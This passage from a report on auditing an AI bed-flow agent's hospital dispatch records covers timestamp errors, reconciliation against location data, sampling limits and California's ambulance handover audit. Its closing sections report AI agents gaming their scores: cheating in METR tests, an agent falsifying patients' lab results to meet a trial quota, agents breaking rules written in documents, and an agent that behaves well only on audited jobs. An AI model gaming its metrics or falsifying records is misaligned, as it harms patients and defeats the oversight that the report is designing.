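| Accept | The transporter, from anywhere | That someone using that login took the job | Whether anyone went to the ward |
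| Arrival | Often no field; the transporter's Start or a ticket printed on the ward may serve | That the transporter had probably reached the ward | Whether the patient was ready |
| Start | The transporter, on the way, at the ward or on leaving with the patient | That someone reported a start | Which of those moments it marks |
| Delay | The transporter, usually at the ward | With a reason such as "patient not ready", that the request may have been early | Whether the patient had been ready earlier |
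| Request for help | The transporter, usually with the patient | That the trip needed more people than planned | Whether the transporter had seen the patient |
| Reassignment | Software or a supervisor, from anywhere | That the first transporter didn't finish the job | Whether the first transporter had already gone to the ward |
| Wristband scan at pickup | The transporter, beside the patient | That the transporter was almost certainly with that patient | When they left |
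| Complete | The transporter, at the destination | That someone reported the end of the trip | When the patient arrived, and whether a handover took place |

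## How closely recorded times match observed events

A cleaner's scan-in can be completely out of the agent's reach and still be wrong. To measure how wrong, someone has to watch the event, note when it happens, and compare that with the record:

error = recorded time − observed time

There seems to be no published comparison of recorded and observed times for cleaning or transport jobs. The best figures come from emergency departments, where managers also judge performance by timestamps. A negative error means the recorded time is earlier than the observed time.

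### Staff entries and badge readings

Gordon, Flottemesch and Asplin (2008), in *Accuracy Evaluation of Emergency Department Tracking System Timestamps*, tested two kinds of tracking in one emergency department. In the active system, staff recorded events with a keyboard and mouse. In the passive system, sensors detected badges that staff wore. An observer noted the times of 901 movements by patients and clinicians, and the researchers matched these times to the timestamps in each system.

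| | Active (staff entries) | Passive (badges) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed events with a matching timestamp | 686 (76%) | 60 (6.7%) |
| Median error | 1.8 minutes early | 1.1 minutes early |
| Middle half of the errors | 30.7 minutes early to 2.9 minutes late | 1.3 to 0.9 minutes early |

Staff entries and badges have similar median errors, but the middle half of the errors spans almost 34 minutes for staff entries and less than half a minute for badges. A quarter of the staff entries were at least half an hour early, which can happen if people record a step before they do it.

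The badge errors cluster so tightly around one minute that they look like a fixed offset, perhaps because two clocks were set differently. An analyst could correct for that by adding a minute to every reading. But the researchers had trouble carrying out this part of the study, and 60 matches are too few to show how the badges would perform in routine use.

Gordon and colleagues recommend reporting medians, and checking the data at each site before using them for anything high-profile. Medians help because a few very early entries can make an average much too early. Suppose five entries have errors of −60, −31, −2, +1 and +3 minutes. Their average is almost 18 minutes early, but their median is only 2 minutes early. The median doesn't correct the two bad entries, so it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know when a particular patient left.

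### Five times checked with a stopwatch

*Operational data integrity during electronic health record implementation in the ED* (2013) compares the times staff entered with observed times at a 200-bed suburban hospital that switched to Epic in June 2011. Assistants with stopwatches set to the US Naval Observatory's master clock followed 122 patients in the four weeks before the switch and 138 in the four weeks after.

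| Event | More than 10 minutes off, before | More than 10 minutes off, after | Median error, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0 |
| Placement in a bed | 6.7% | 2.8% | 0 |
| First evaluation by a clinician | 25.2% | 26.7% | 4 minutes early |
| Decision to admit or discharge | 29.3% | 16.1% | 0 |
| Patient leaves the room | 19.2% | 14.6% | 1 minute late |

The last row comes closest to a vacancy time. The median error was only a minute or two, but between one in seven and one in five of these entries were more than 10 minutes off from the patient's actual departure. A nurse's discharge entry on a ward could easily be as far off.

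Arrival times were much more accurate, probably because staff have to register a patient before they can do much else. *Length of stay as quality indicator in emergency departments*, an analysis of a German registry, also reports that admission times are usually very accurate, because staff are entering insurance details and doing triage, while other times remain hard to record accurately. If the same holds for cleaning, completion marks should be more accurate than scan-ins, because the next patient often can't have the bed until cleaning is marked complete, while usually nothing depends on the scan-in. This is a guess, but a hospital could test it.

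An interval can be less accurate than the two times used to calculate it, because it combines the errors in both. After the switch, 38% of the intervals from bed placement to clinician evaluation were off by more than 10 minutes, a higher share than for either time alone.

The percentages leave out some serious faults. For eight days after the switch, the new system recorded every discharged patient as leaving at 23:59. For 12 days, admitted patients' recorded arrival and bed times were identical. Conflicting software upgrades caused both faults. A faulty database query also dropped 18 patients, 13% of the sample, whose records existed. The researchers treated all these times as missing. If they had kept the false ones, the department would have seemed to slow down after the switch. A hospital that installs a flow agent during a software upgrade could similarly find a false slowdown or a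 false improvement.

The researchers also looked for impossible sequences, such as a discharge before an admission, but they don't report what share of records had them. VA OIG's *VHA Needs More Reliable Data* (2021), a much larger audit by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, does report a share. It covered 4.6 million visits to 110 emergency departments. In about 449,000 of them, roughly 10%, the record showed a doctor taking the patient before a nurse had done triage. About 16% of these visits involved urgent patients, for whom seeing the doctor first may be the right order, so not all of the records were wrong.

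### What studies of location tags measure

Location tags don't rely on anyone pressing a button, but most tests of them measure whether the system locates a tag correctly, not whether it correctly records when a job starts.

Marini, Tag and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Mobility and Room Occupancy in Clinical Settings*, report 96% accuracy for a Bluetooth system in a hospital's operating ward. To test it, a researcher walked between rooms carrying tags and logged each move on a phone, in 18 sessions of about 15 minutes on a single day. The team then compared the logged routes with the system's reconstructed routes second by second. The 96% measures how similar the two sequences were, which isn't exactly the share of seconds in the right room. The team also used these walks to choose the filter setting that gave the best score, which probably inflates the result.

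With that setting, the system could miss visits shorter than 15 seconds and shift the recorded times of room changes by a few seconds. Neither would matter much for timing a 40-minute clean. However, a cleaner who opens the door, sees a patient in the bed and leaves might be there for only 10 seconds, and an auditor would want to find that kind of visit.

Other systems have done worse in daily use. In *Measuring impact of a quality improvement initiative on glaucoma clinic flow*, the system agreed with direct observation about 80% of the time for both patients and staff, and the researchers had to exclude one exam room because of interference from the room next door. In *Staff and Facility Utilization in Direct Patient Transfer*, a hospital's system correctly detected 63% of the possible stroke patients who were tagged. Of the rest, some arrived while the system was down, some had tags that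 had probably ended up on a nurse, and others had tags that may have been under a blanket.

Ultrawideband radio tags can record position far more precisely. *Quantifying Spatial Shadow Zones and Their Association With Hospital Falls* reports an average error of 35 centimetres, measured by moving a tagged workstation along a set route. That is precise enough to tell one bed from the next, but it doesn't show whether cleaning has started, because a cleaner beside a bed may still be waiting for the patient to leave.

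### How far the evidence carries over to cleaning and transport

Cleaning times could well be more accurate than the times emergency doctors record, because a doctor may be treating several patients and typing up notes later, while a cleaner usually has one room at a time and may be carrying a phone. But the cleaner may be wearing gloves, and recording the start time doesn't help them clean the room. It's hard to say whether these obstacles outweigh the advantages.

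The two emergency studies are also old, and the stopwatch study covers the weeks around a major software change, when errors were probably atypical. The pattern of small median errors and a minority of very large ones seems most likely to carry over.

Recent work hasn't filled the gap. *Methods to validate structured electronic health record data from emergency departments*, by Brown, Oh and colleagues, again covers emergency care. Battjes and colleagues timed cleaners at work and note that studies rarely publish cleaning times, but timing a clean doesn't test the dispatch record unless someone compares the two. The London porter study, *How to Manage Red Alert in Emergency and Disaster Unit*, assumes that porters report the end of a job quickly.

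A hospital could check this itself fairly cheaply by having an observer follow 50 jobs across all shifts, with a watch set to the dispatch server's clock. It could then report the median error, the range of the middle half of the errors, and the number of missing entries. Fifty jobs would give a rough idea of the usual error but could easily miss a serious fault that affects one job in a hundred.

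Observers can also make mistakes. *The quality of pre-announcement communication and the accuracy of estimated arrival time* acknowledges that its observers could miss key moments, even though each followed only one patient at a time. In the stopwatch study, an assistant could follow five at once. Staff who know they are being timed may also press buttons more promptly than usual, so this kind of check will tend to understate the everyday error in recorded times.

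### Common errors in recorded times

The simplest error is a late entry. For example, a transporter delivers a patient at 14:43, helps them onto the X-ray table, and presses Complete at 14:51. Late entry is also common at discharge. According to the German registry analysis, a patient may have left the department well before administrative staff close the file.

Batch entry gives several events nearly the same recorded time. If a cleaner finishes rooms at 14:10, 14:50 and 15:35, then marks all three complete at 15:40, the entries are 90, 50 and 5 minutes late. People also enter batches before the events happen. In the Veterans Affairs audit, about 152,000 visits involved a doctor who had taken on three or more patients within one minute. One department's director said doctors there did this to share out the work before they had seen the patients or read their charts.

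Rounding matters mainly for short intervals. Meephu and colleagues print a sample of 19 hospital transfers, timed in whole minutes, and in 16 of them the departure is one minute after the request. If the log drops the seconds, a one-minute gap could be anywhere from one second (10:10:59 to 10:11:00) to almost two minutes (10:10:00 to 10:11:59). Dropping the seconds makes each time about 30 seconds early on average, but this bias cancels out in an interval if both times lose their seconds.

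Unsynchronised clocks can put events in the wrong order even when staff press the right button at the right moment. Srour and Badr (2017), in *Time Synchronization in Emergency Response Time Measurement*, studied an ambulance dispatch system in which a server timed the creation of each call and workstations timed the later steps. In 89% of 24,391 usable records, staff appeared to have scheduled the ambulance before the call was created. The median discrepancy was 70 seconds. Small drifts are enough to cause this, since a clock that drifts by 280 milliseconds every five minutes will be off by about 80 seconds after a day.

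The system had only limited clock synchronisation, so the study could show something close to the worst case. But the researchers could detect only errors large enough to produce a negative interval. An error in the other direction would just have made the wait look longer.

A flow agent could create the same arrangement if its own server timed the request and the cleaner's phone timed the scan-in. An auditor should ask which device supplies each time. If the dispatch server times everything on receipt, differences between clocks no longer matter, but a tap made in a basement with no signal may be recorded at the time the phone reconnected. Setting all the clocks once isn't enough. Relias Media's *Synchronize timepieces in your trauma room* describes research in which the benefit soon wore off, and recommends a monthly log of how far off each clock is. With that log, an auditor could bound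 the error in an old record.

Missing values distort averages most when they aren't spread evenly. In the ambulance study, 15% of records had no arrival time because the crew hadn't reported it. Suppose a hospital cleans 80 beds on quiet days, with a turnaround of 60 minutes each, and 20 on busy days, at 180 minutes each. The true average is 84 minutes. If cleaners forget to mark completion for half of the busy-day jobs, the average of the remaining records is 73 minutes, and the hospital looks 11 minutes faster than it is.

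### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Random errors are early for some jobs and late for others, so they mostly cancel out in an average. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ minutes, the standard error of an average over n jobs is:

σ / √n

If random errors in the recorded times are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the standard error of the average is 10 minutes for one job, 1 minute for 100 jobs and 0.1 minutes for 10,000. Averaging more jobs does not reduce a systematic error, such as every scan-in being recorded two minutes late.

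How much two minutes matters depends on the interval. Forty minutes is a realistic length for a clean: Infection Control Today reports professional guidance of about 40 to 45 minutes for cleaning a room after discharge. Five minutes is a realistic response time for transport, and matches the average wait in the baseline that Kataria and colleagues report. To see both in one record, imagine a cleaner who starts five minutes after the request and works for 40:

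| Interval | True length | Scan-in pressed 2 minutes late | Cleaner's phone clock 2 minutes fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to scan-in | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Scan-in to completion | 40 minutes | 38 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Request to completion | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 47 minutes |

Pressing the button late makes the clean look 5% shorter, which hardly anyone would notice, but it makes the response look 40% longer. If the hospital had a six-minute response target, the job would miss it. The fast clock doesn't affect the recorded cleaning time, because the same phone records both the start and the end.

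A steady bias does less harm when a hospital compares two periods. If the true response time falls from five minutes to four after the agent's launch, and scan-ins are two minutes late throughout, the recorded time falls from seven to six, which preserves the one-minute improvement. But if the hospital also introduces room codes that month and the two-minute delay disappears, the recorded time falls from seven to four, and the agent may get credit for all three minutes.

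Random errors in recorded times can change the share of jobs that meet a target, even when the average stays the same. In an invented example, 80% of transport jobs get a response in 4 minutes and 20% in 12, and the target is 5 minutes. Each recorded response time is two minutes too short or too long, with equal probability. Half of the 4-minute jobs are therefore recorded as taking 6 minutes and miss the target, while none of the 12-minute jobs meets it. The recorded share falls from 80% to 40%, although the average is still 5.6 minutes.

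In a simulation, Ward, Self and Froehle (2015), *Effects of Common Data Errors in Electronic Health Records*, introduced errors into the records of 7,348 emergency visits at rates of 2%, 4% and 7%. Even small errors measurably changed the share of visits that appeared to meet their goals, and short intervals were more sensitive than long ones.

### Workers have their own reasons to misreport

Some systematic errors are deliberate, because workers know which interval their manager looks at. A cleaner judged on response time has a reason to mark the start early, from the corridor or the lift, while one judged on cleaning time has a reason to mark it late. If the limit is 45 minutes and the room needs 50, the cleaner can mark the job complete at 45 and keep working, and the bed board will show the bed as available five minutes too soon.

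When a cleaner marks a job complete five minutes early, a flow agent scored on turnaround also gains five minutes, even if it had no access to the completion field and did nothing to cause the early mark. So an auditor who has established that a field is independent of the agent still has to ask who benefits if it's wrong. Records can also be biased against the agent, since dispatchers who expect it to replace them may record its mistakes more readily than their own.

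A new contract can change the bias in recorded times just as the agent is introduced. Suppose a cleaning contractor starts earning a bonus for fast turnaround in the month the agent goes live, and completion times that used to be accurate are now recorded six minutes early on average. Turnaround will appear six minutes faster even if cleaning takes as long as before, and collecting another year of data won't remove the error.

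The Veterans Affairs audit found more than 14,700 edits that made emergency stays at the Baltimore medical center look shorter, affecting about 30% of visits over two years. The emergency department's director had made nearly all of them. About 7,100 changed the time by exact multiples of 60 minutes, and about 3,700 brought a stay under the six-hour threshold. When VA OIG checked 30 of his edits against patients' records, it found no support for 22. He said he couldn't explain them, and the auditors found no evidence that he had received a bonus for the better figures. The health system's four automatic data checks had never rated Baltimore's data unreliable.

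Reported times that match the target exactly also deserve some suspicion. *Efficiency in the Endoscopy Unit* reports a survey of five Toronto hospitals about the time between procedures. Three allowed 5 minutes and two allowed 10, and all five said their observed times were similar to the time allowed. That may be true, but it would mean the second group took about twice as long as the first to do much the same work.

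The best evidence on how cleaning departments judge their own work concerns thoroughness rather than time. In Knelson, Ramadanovic and colleagues' *Self-monitoring by Environmental Services May Not Accurately Measure Thoroughness* (2017), a Duke University study, supervisors and research assistants both used fluorescent markers to check cleaning. The research assistants passed only 52.4% of surfaces, while the supervisors passed a far higher share. In Infectious Disease News' *Study questions effectiveness of EVS to monitor hospital room cleanliness* (2017), Deverick Anderson, one of the researchers, doubts that outright cheating explains the gap. He thinks people give more credit to their own team, and suspects that supervisors kept marking similar spots. A supervisor who fills in a forgotten completion time could also favor the team without meaning to deceive anyone.

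The Duke researchers suggest that hospitals unable to use outside observers throughout should have them check a sample of rooms. The same approach would work for times, if the visits are unannounced. Reviewing edits is cheaper, but it won't catch a cleaner who taps Complete five minutes early, because the first entry is wrong and nobody needs to change it. After the audit, Veterans Affairs began checking changes to departure times every quarter, and by April 2021 its program director reported that no emergency department was editing more than 0.1% of its records.

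## Checking dispatch records against other sources

An observer with a watch can show how far off recorded times usually are, but nobody can watch every job. To check a whole month of an agent's requests, an auditor needs records that another person or system was already keeping. In reconciliation, the auditor matches dispatch records one by one to this other source and examines what doesn't match, as an accountant checks a ledger against a bank statement.

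### Choosing a source for the vacancy time

The dispatch record doesn't include the vacancy time, V, so the auditor should look for that first, in a source the agent can't write to. No common source detects the exact moment a patient leaves a bed for good.

A location tag on the patient is a fairly good check on when a room was vacated, because the system logs when the tag leaves. The tag also leaves when a patient goes for a scan, so the auditor might count a vacancy only if it stays away for two hours. Location errors are harder to deal with. NHS England's *Implementing RTLS for asset tracking and capacity management* describes a trial at Princess Alexandra Hospital in Essex that at first located tagged equipment only to within about 6 metres. If two neighbouring rooms shared a Wi-Fi access point, a device in one could appear to be in the other. The hospital later moved to a more accurate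 system. In a cleaning audit, one such error causes two mismatches: a vacancy in a room that nobody left, and a cleaning request for a room that still seems occupied.

In the same trial, clinical and estates teams had different names for the same rooms, so staff didn't recognise the locations on the list. An auditor should make a table of equivalent names before matching records.

Princess Alexandra also looked into tracking patients indirectly, through tags on beds and wheelchairs. A bed tag shows when a porter wheels the bed away, but not when the patient gets up and walks out.

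A bed-exit sensor, which hospitals use mainly to prevent falls, detects when weight leaves the mattress. It can't distinguish a patient going home from one moving to the chair beside the bed. Staff may also switch it off for patients who walk safely, including many who are about to go home.

A nurse can record a patient's departure without any equipment, but may do so late. NHS England reports that manual updates on discharges and bed cleaning at Princess Alexandra were often inconsistent and delayed. Kontakt.io's *Hospital Bed Management System for Rapid Room Turnover* claims that hospitals lose an average of two hours per room between a patient leaving and someone documenting it, but gives no source for the figure.

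Using two sources that fail for different reasons helps. If the tag left at 13:46 and the nurse recorded 13:45, the auditor can be fairly confident of V. If the bed sensor registered an exit at 12:30 and the nurse recorded 13:45, the patient may have spent the time between in the chair, and a cleaner couldn't have started while the patient was still there.

### Sources for arrival and finish

A cleaner's location badge can confirm a scan-in. If the scan-in is at 16:21 and the badge entered the room at 16:33, the cleaner probably scanned in before arriving. The time the badge left the room is a rough check on completion, though a cleaner may step out to fetch supplies.

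For transport, the auditor can compare the transporter's completion mark with the destination's own entry, such as an imaging check-in. That entry may be a few minutes late if the reception desk is busy, so a small gap doesn't mean the mark was early.

The next patient's arrival sets a limit on when cleaning could have finished. Suppose the cleaner marks a room complete at 17:01. If the next patient arrived at 16:50, either the cleaner marked it late or the patient went into a room that wasn't ready. If the next patient arrived at 21:00, the auditor learns only that the room was probably ready by then.

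| Source | What it detects | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient tag | The tag leaving the room | Patients without tags, and tags left behind | The location system's administrators, or its vendor |
| Bed or wheelchair tag | The equipment moving | A patient who walks out | The location system's administrators, or its vendor |
| Bed-exit sensor | Weight leaving the mattress | Whether the patient will return | Ward staff, who can switch it off |
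| Nurse's departure entry | The time the nurse gives | Any delay or guess in that time | Ward staff, perhaps after a prompt from the agent |
| Direct observation | The departure itself | Every job outside the observed hours | The auditor |
| Cleaner's badge | The badge entering and leaving | What the cleaner does in the room | The location system's administrators, and whoever wears the badge |
| Destination scan or check-in | The patient's arrival at the department | Time spent waiting to check in | The destination's staff |
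| Next patient's arrival | The latest time cleaning could have ended | How long the clean bed stood empty | Staff on the receiving ward |

The last column matters most when one company supplies both the location system and the flow agent. In that case, the auditor should get the readings from a store the hospital controls and have the IT department confirm that the agent's account can't change them.

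### When a location signal prompts the agent

If a location signal prompts the agent to request cleaning, the request isn't independent of the signal, but the stored signal can still be a good check on the request.

Suppose a patient's tag leaves the room at 14:00 and the agent requests cleaning at 14:30. The stored reading shows that the agent had the information for half an hour before it made the request. The reading can also reveal a request for the wrong bed, or one that no signal prompted.

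This works only if the agent can't alter or filter the readings. Many systems discard short absences to avoid false alarms. If the agent discards them and the hospital stores only the remaining readings, a bed that the agent ignored won't appear on the list of vacancies. The agent could miss 28 beds out of 400 and still seem to have requested cleaning for every vacated bed. The auditor therefore needs the readings from before they reached the agent.

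For a sample of jobs, the auditor should compare the signal that triggered the request with a source that didn't prompt the agent, such as the nurse's entry. Comparing a request with its own trigger can't show that the trigger was right. If a tag falls off in the corridor while the patient is still in bed, the signal and the request will agree, and both will be wrong. The trigger can also be late. A trigger like Kontakt.io's depends on the patient leaving the building, so if the walk to the exit takes 15 minutes, a request sent within a second of the signal still comes 15 minutes after the bed became empty.

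### Starting the match from vacated beds

If the agent never requested cleaning for a bed, there is no dispatch record to find, so the auditor should start with a list of vacated beds and look for a cleaning request for each one.

In an invented example, a flow agent makes all the cleaning requests on several wards. Over a month, patient tags show 400 vacancies, and the dispatch system has 385 requests after the auditor has linked cancelled jobs to their replacements. Of these requests, 372 match a vacancy. That leaves 28 vacancies without a request (7% of 400) and 13 requests without a vacancy (3.4% of 385). An auditor who only checked each request for a matching vacancy would report a match rate of nearly 97% and miss the 28 vacancies without a request.

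To count as a match, a request must be for the same bed and fall within a set time of the vacancy. Each vacancy can match only one request, and each request only one vacancy. The auditor also has to choose the window:

| Window around the vacancy | Matches | Vacancies left over | Requests left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes before to 30 minutes after | 318 | 82 | 67 |
| 30 minutes before to 2 hours after | 359 | 41 | 26 |
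| 1 hour before to 4 hours after | 372 | 28 | 13 |
| 2 hours before to 12 hours after | 374 | 26 | 11 |

If the time window for matching departures to requests is too narrow, a late request looks like two separate faults, a vacancy nobody reported and a request for an occupied bed. A wide window can match unrelated events. Here the last increase in the window adds only two matches, and both pair one patient's departure with the request made after the next patient left the same bed. The window should therefore end when another patient arrives in the bed, even if time remains.

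It's best to choose the window using a month of records from before the agent's launch. An auditor who tries several windows on the agent's own data may unintentionally choose the one that gives the expected answer.

### Reading the cases that don't match

A mismatch can be the agent's mistake, a fault in the location system or a sensible decision by staff. With only 41 leftover entries, the auditor can look at all of them. In the example, the nurses' notes and the location data give these explanations:

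| Explanation | Vacancies left over | Requests left over | Does it count against the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two systems had different names for the bed | 5 | 5 | No |
| The patient came back after a long procedure | 9 | 0 | No |
| Staff cleaned the bed without opening a job | 8 | 0 | Only if they had given up waiting for the agent |
| Nobody requested cleaning for hours | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| The patient left, but the tag had failed | 0 | 4 | No |
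| The discharge fell through and the patient stayed | 0 | 4 | Yes, unless the agent asked before staff changed the plan |

The tags recorded 400 vacancies, but nine weren't real and the tags missed four others, so the true number was 395. The agent overlooked six beds that needed cleaning, or 1.5% of the true vacancies, and up to four of its 385 requests, or 1%, were for beds that never became empty. Both rates are much lower than the raw 7% and 3.4%, so an auditor who published the raw rates would have blamed the agent mainly for faults in the location data.

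Errors in the location system could also hide the agent's mistakes. A tag that stops working in the room never registers a departure, so if the agent overlooks that bed too, the bed appears on neither list. The auditor can look for such beds by comparing the list of vacancies with the hospital's admissions record. If one bed had two patients in a row with no vacancy listed between them, the location system missed a departure.

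The times and locations of the six overlooked beds are also worth checking. If all six were on one ward, someone may have forgotten to connect that ward. If they were all in the hours when cleaners are busiest, the agent may be leaving out the beds that would hurt its turnaround score.

### Calculating the request delay

For each of the 372 matched jobs, the auditor can now calculate the request delay, R − V, and add it to the recorded turnaround to get the true empty time. Doing the same for the nurses' requests from before the launch gives a comparison. In the example, the averages in minutes are:

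| | Request delay (R − V) | Recorded turnaround (C − R) | True empty time (C − V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, before the launch | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Agent, after the launch | 38 | 72 | 110 |

The turnaround score improved by 23 minutes, but the average bed stood empty for five minutes longer.

These averages leave out the six beds that went hours without a request. If each was empty for five hours, including them would raise the agent's average empty time from 110 minutes to 113. The auditor should also look for similar beds in the nurses' period.

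An agent that asks 20 minutes early for half the beds and 20 minutes late for the rest has an average delay of zero, even though every request was mistimed. The auditor should also report how many requests came before the vacancy and how many came long after it. A matched request can still have been false when the agent sent it, because the chosen window accepts requests up to an hour early. A delay of minus two minutes may only reflect the usual error in recorded times, so the auditor needs a tolerance, such as five minutes, before calling a request early.

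### How many jobs to check by hand

Matching requests to location data is reliable only if that data is accurate, so the auditor should also check a random sample of requests more thoroughly, using nurses' notes, check-ins at other departments and the unprocessed sensor readings. Before starting, the auditor should define what counts as a false entry, such as a request for immediate cleaning that the agent sent more than five minutes before the patient left.

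Finding no false entries doesn't prove that there are none. If p is the true share of false requests, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For n = 300, p is 0.99%, and the approximation 3 / n gives 1%. If 1% of the agent's requests were false, a sample of 300 would contain at least one false request about 95% of the time.

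| Requests checked | Upper limit if none are false | Upper limit if one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

At 385 requests a month, a 1% limit still allows about 46 false requests a year. The limit applies only to the requests as a whole. If 30 of the 300 sampled requests came from night shifts, the limit for nights is 9.5%, so a hospital worried about nights should sample more night requests.

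The calculation assumes the checker recognises every false entry. If the checker catches only 80% of them, the limit for 300 clean checks rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

A more serious error arises if the agent knows which jobs the auditor will check. Suppose 5% of its requests are false, except that it waits for confirmation that the bed is empty whenever a job is in the sample. The auditor finds no false requests in 300 checks and reports an upper limit of 1%, when the true rate is nearly 5%. This can happen without any plan to deceive if the vendor keeps adjusting the agent until it does well on the audited wards, because it may then do well only there.

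The agent must not choose the sample or supply the list it comes from, because it could leave out the doubtful jobs. The auditor should wait until the month is over, save a copy of the records, and draw the sample at random from the dispatch database. Direct observation has to be planned in advance, so the auditor should keep the schedule out of any calendar, staff roster or message system the agent can read.

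### California's ambulance handover audit

California already runs a large audit of this kind for ambulances. When a crew brings a patient to an emergency department, it has to stay until hospital staff take over. Local agencies set a limit of at most 30 minutes on this wait, to be met for 90% of patients. The ambulance crew's electronic record supplies both the arrival time and the transfer time, so a hospital can fail the standard because of times another organisation entered. Similarly, when an agent opens a cleaning department's jobs, the department can be judged on times it did not enter.

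The state's Emergency Medical Services Authority (EMSA) introduced the audit under a 2023 law. EMSA's *Delivering Equitable and Person-Centered Care* (2025), the original text of the rules, gives the hospital two chances to check the crew's times. At the handover, a doctor, nurse or other authorised staff member signs the crew's record electronically, which adds a separate time stamp. Later, the hospital can use an online audit tool to compare the crew's times with its own. The hospital can view but not edit its own patients' ambulance records, which it matches using details such as name and date of birth.

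If the times differ, the hospital notifies the ambulance provider and the local agency, which arranges a joint review. If the reviewers accept the hospital's version, the provider corrects its record by the 15th of the following month. Otherwise the crew's times stand, but the hospital enters its own times in separate fields so that EMSA can measure the effect of the disagreement. San Diego County EMS also lets ambulance providers make corrections without a joint review.

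Even when two parties observe the events, each event must be carefully defined. San Diego County EMS's *Ambulance Patient Offload Time and Transfer of Care Information* gives two examples of arrival, the ambulance's wheels stopping in the bay and the crew entering the care area. A GPS signal can record the first automatically, but a button press a few minutes later might be just as accurate if the crew means the second. EMSA's *Tacking Ambulance Patient Offload Delays* (2025) explains that staff can't always sign at the moment of transfer, when the wait ends. The state therefore uses the transfer time to calculate the wait and the signature only to validate it.

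There are enough disputes to affect results. *Exceedance of Ambulance Patient Offload (APOT) Standards* (Basnett and Garzon, 2025) reports 9,027 discrepancies in audits from 111 hospitals for November 2025. Sixty-four of the hospitals were over their local limit, and 24 of those might have met it if the ambulance providers had accepted every correction. The discrepancies are claims by hospitals, which benefit from shorter times, so the figures don't show how often the crews were wrong. For about 36% of the discrepancies, the correction wouldn't have brought the wait under the limit.

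A hospital copying this system should check a random sample of records. San Diego County EMS passes on EMSA's advice that hospitals concentrate on the records most likely to affect their compliance, and EMSA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2026) proposed restricting the audit to waits over the limit. Selecting records this way saves work, but it mostly corrects errors that made the hospital look slow. Suppose 870 of 1,000 patients were handed over on time. Crews wrongly recorded 40 of those handovers as late and 40 late ones as on time, so the recorded on-time total is still 870. If the hospital contests only the waits recorded as late, the total rises to 910, and the hospital passes a 90% standard with a true rate of 87%. An EVS manager who contested only the agent's unfavourable request times would bias the turnaround figures in the same way.

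The California audit also starts from the ambulance records, so a hospital can't contest a record that is missing. EMSA expected about 220,000 usable records a month but had only about 190,000 for November. The total was back above 222,000 for January, but Basnett and Garzon (2026) still warn in *Exceedance of Ambulance Patient Offload (APOT) Standards* that some providers' missing records may bias the results. Comparing the ambulance records with each hospital's own list of ambulance arrivals would show which are missing.

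If the original time stands in a dispute, the party that entered it has little reason to cooperate. In *Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the California Hospital Association complains that some ambulance providers and local agencies decline to take part, and that EMSA keeps publishing times the hospitals have tried to correct. In an earlier letter, the association described cases in which a provider agreed that a time was wrong but didn't change it or missed the deadline. The association represents the hospitals, so it isn't neutral, but its complaint is consistent with the incentives. It also credits the audit at one hospital where waits improved by 52% in a year, but doesn't separate the effect of faster handovers from that of corrected records.

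EMSA has since revised the system. CHA News' *EMSA Pausing Audit Tool Compliance Activities Through August* reported that EMSA was pausing audits and compliance evaluations through August 2026. According to CHA News' *EMSA Relaunches Audit Tool*, amended rules took effect on 23 July and the tool returned on 1 September. One change that EMSA had proposed in January would prevent an ambulance's record from showing it back in service before the hospital has signed for the patient. A cleaning audit could easily copy this check by flagging any job recorded as finished before the patient had left.

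## Deciding what the agent may write and how it is scored

Reconciliation finds false and late requests after they are made. A hospital can prevent some of them by limiting what the flow agent can write, and it can choose a score that rewards the agent less for the rest. Recent tests suggest that hospitals shouldn't rely on an AI agent to avoid exploiting a weak score.

### AI agents that exploit their scores

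In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies to improve a result. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and it considers none of the three estimates robust.

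A hospital similarly has to choose which of a flow agent's jobs to count, including whether to count cancelled jobs and requests for occupied beds. It should decide before launch, because afterwards people will know which choice makes the agent look good.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. According to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), it persists across model generations despite better training. It doesn't require a plan to deceive. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers agents that find weaknesses in the scoring while exploring the task normally. A flow agent could learn to hold requests through the same kind of exploration. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing computer systems, some agents tried to pass the checks with a temporary fix instead of a lasting one.

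*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a hospital's situation. It tested 12 models on 40 simulated tasks in which a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules, including 19 from healthcare, drug development and clinical trials. The share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. In one run, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a trial, but only 30 qualified. It used its write access to patient records to change the lab results of 25 others.

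Each task came in two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only mentioned it. Across 473 pairs of runs, agents broke the rules 34% of the time when ordered to reach the target and 29% of the time when it was only mentioned. Rewording "cut turnaround to 90 minutes" as "our target is 90 minutes" would therefore probably not help much.

Li and colleagues present these as stress tests, not as estimates of how often agents misbehave in real use. Other AI models judged the runs. None of these works documents a flow agent gaming its score in a real hospital, but they give hospitals a good reason to withhold any permission the agent doesn't need.

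### Five limits on what the agent can write

A hospital could give the agent full access to the dispatch system and tell it in a policy document not to mark jobs complete. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such rules work by giving 12 models that anyone can download tasks in simulated organisations, including a regional health system. The agents could finish each task only by breaking a rule.

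| Where the rule appeared | Violations | Violations when told to keep going until the task was done |
|---|---|---|
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| The user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

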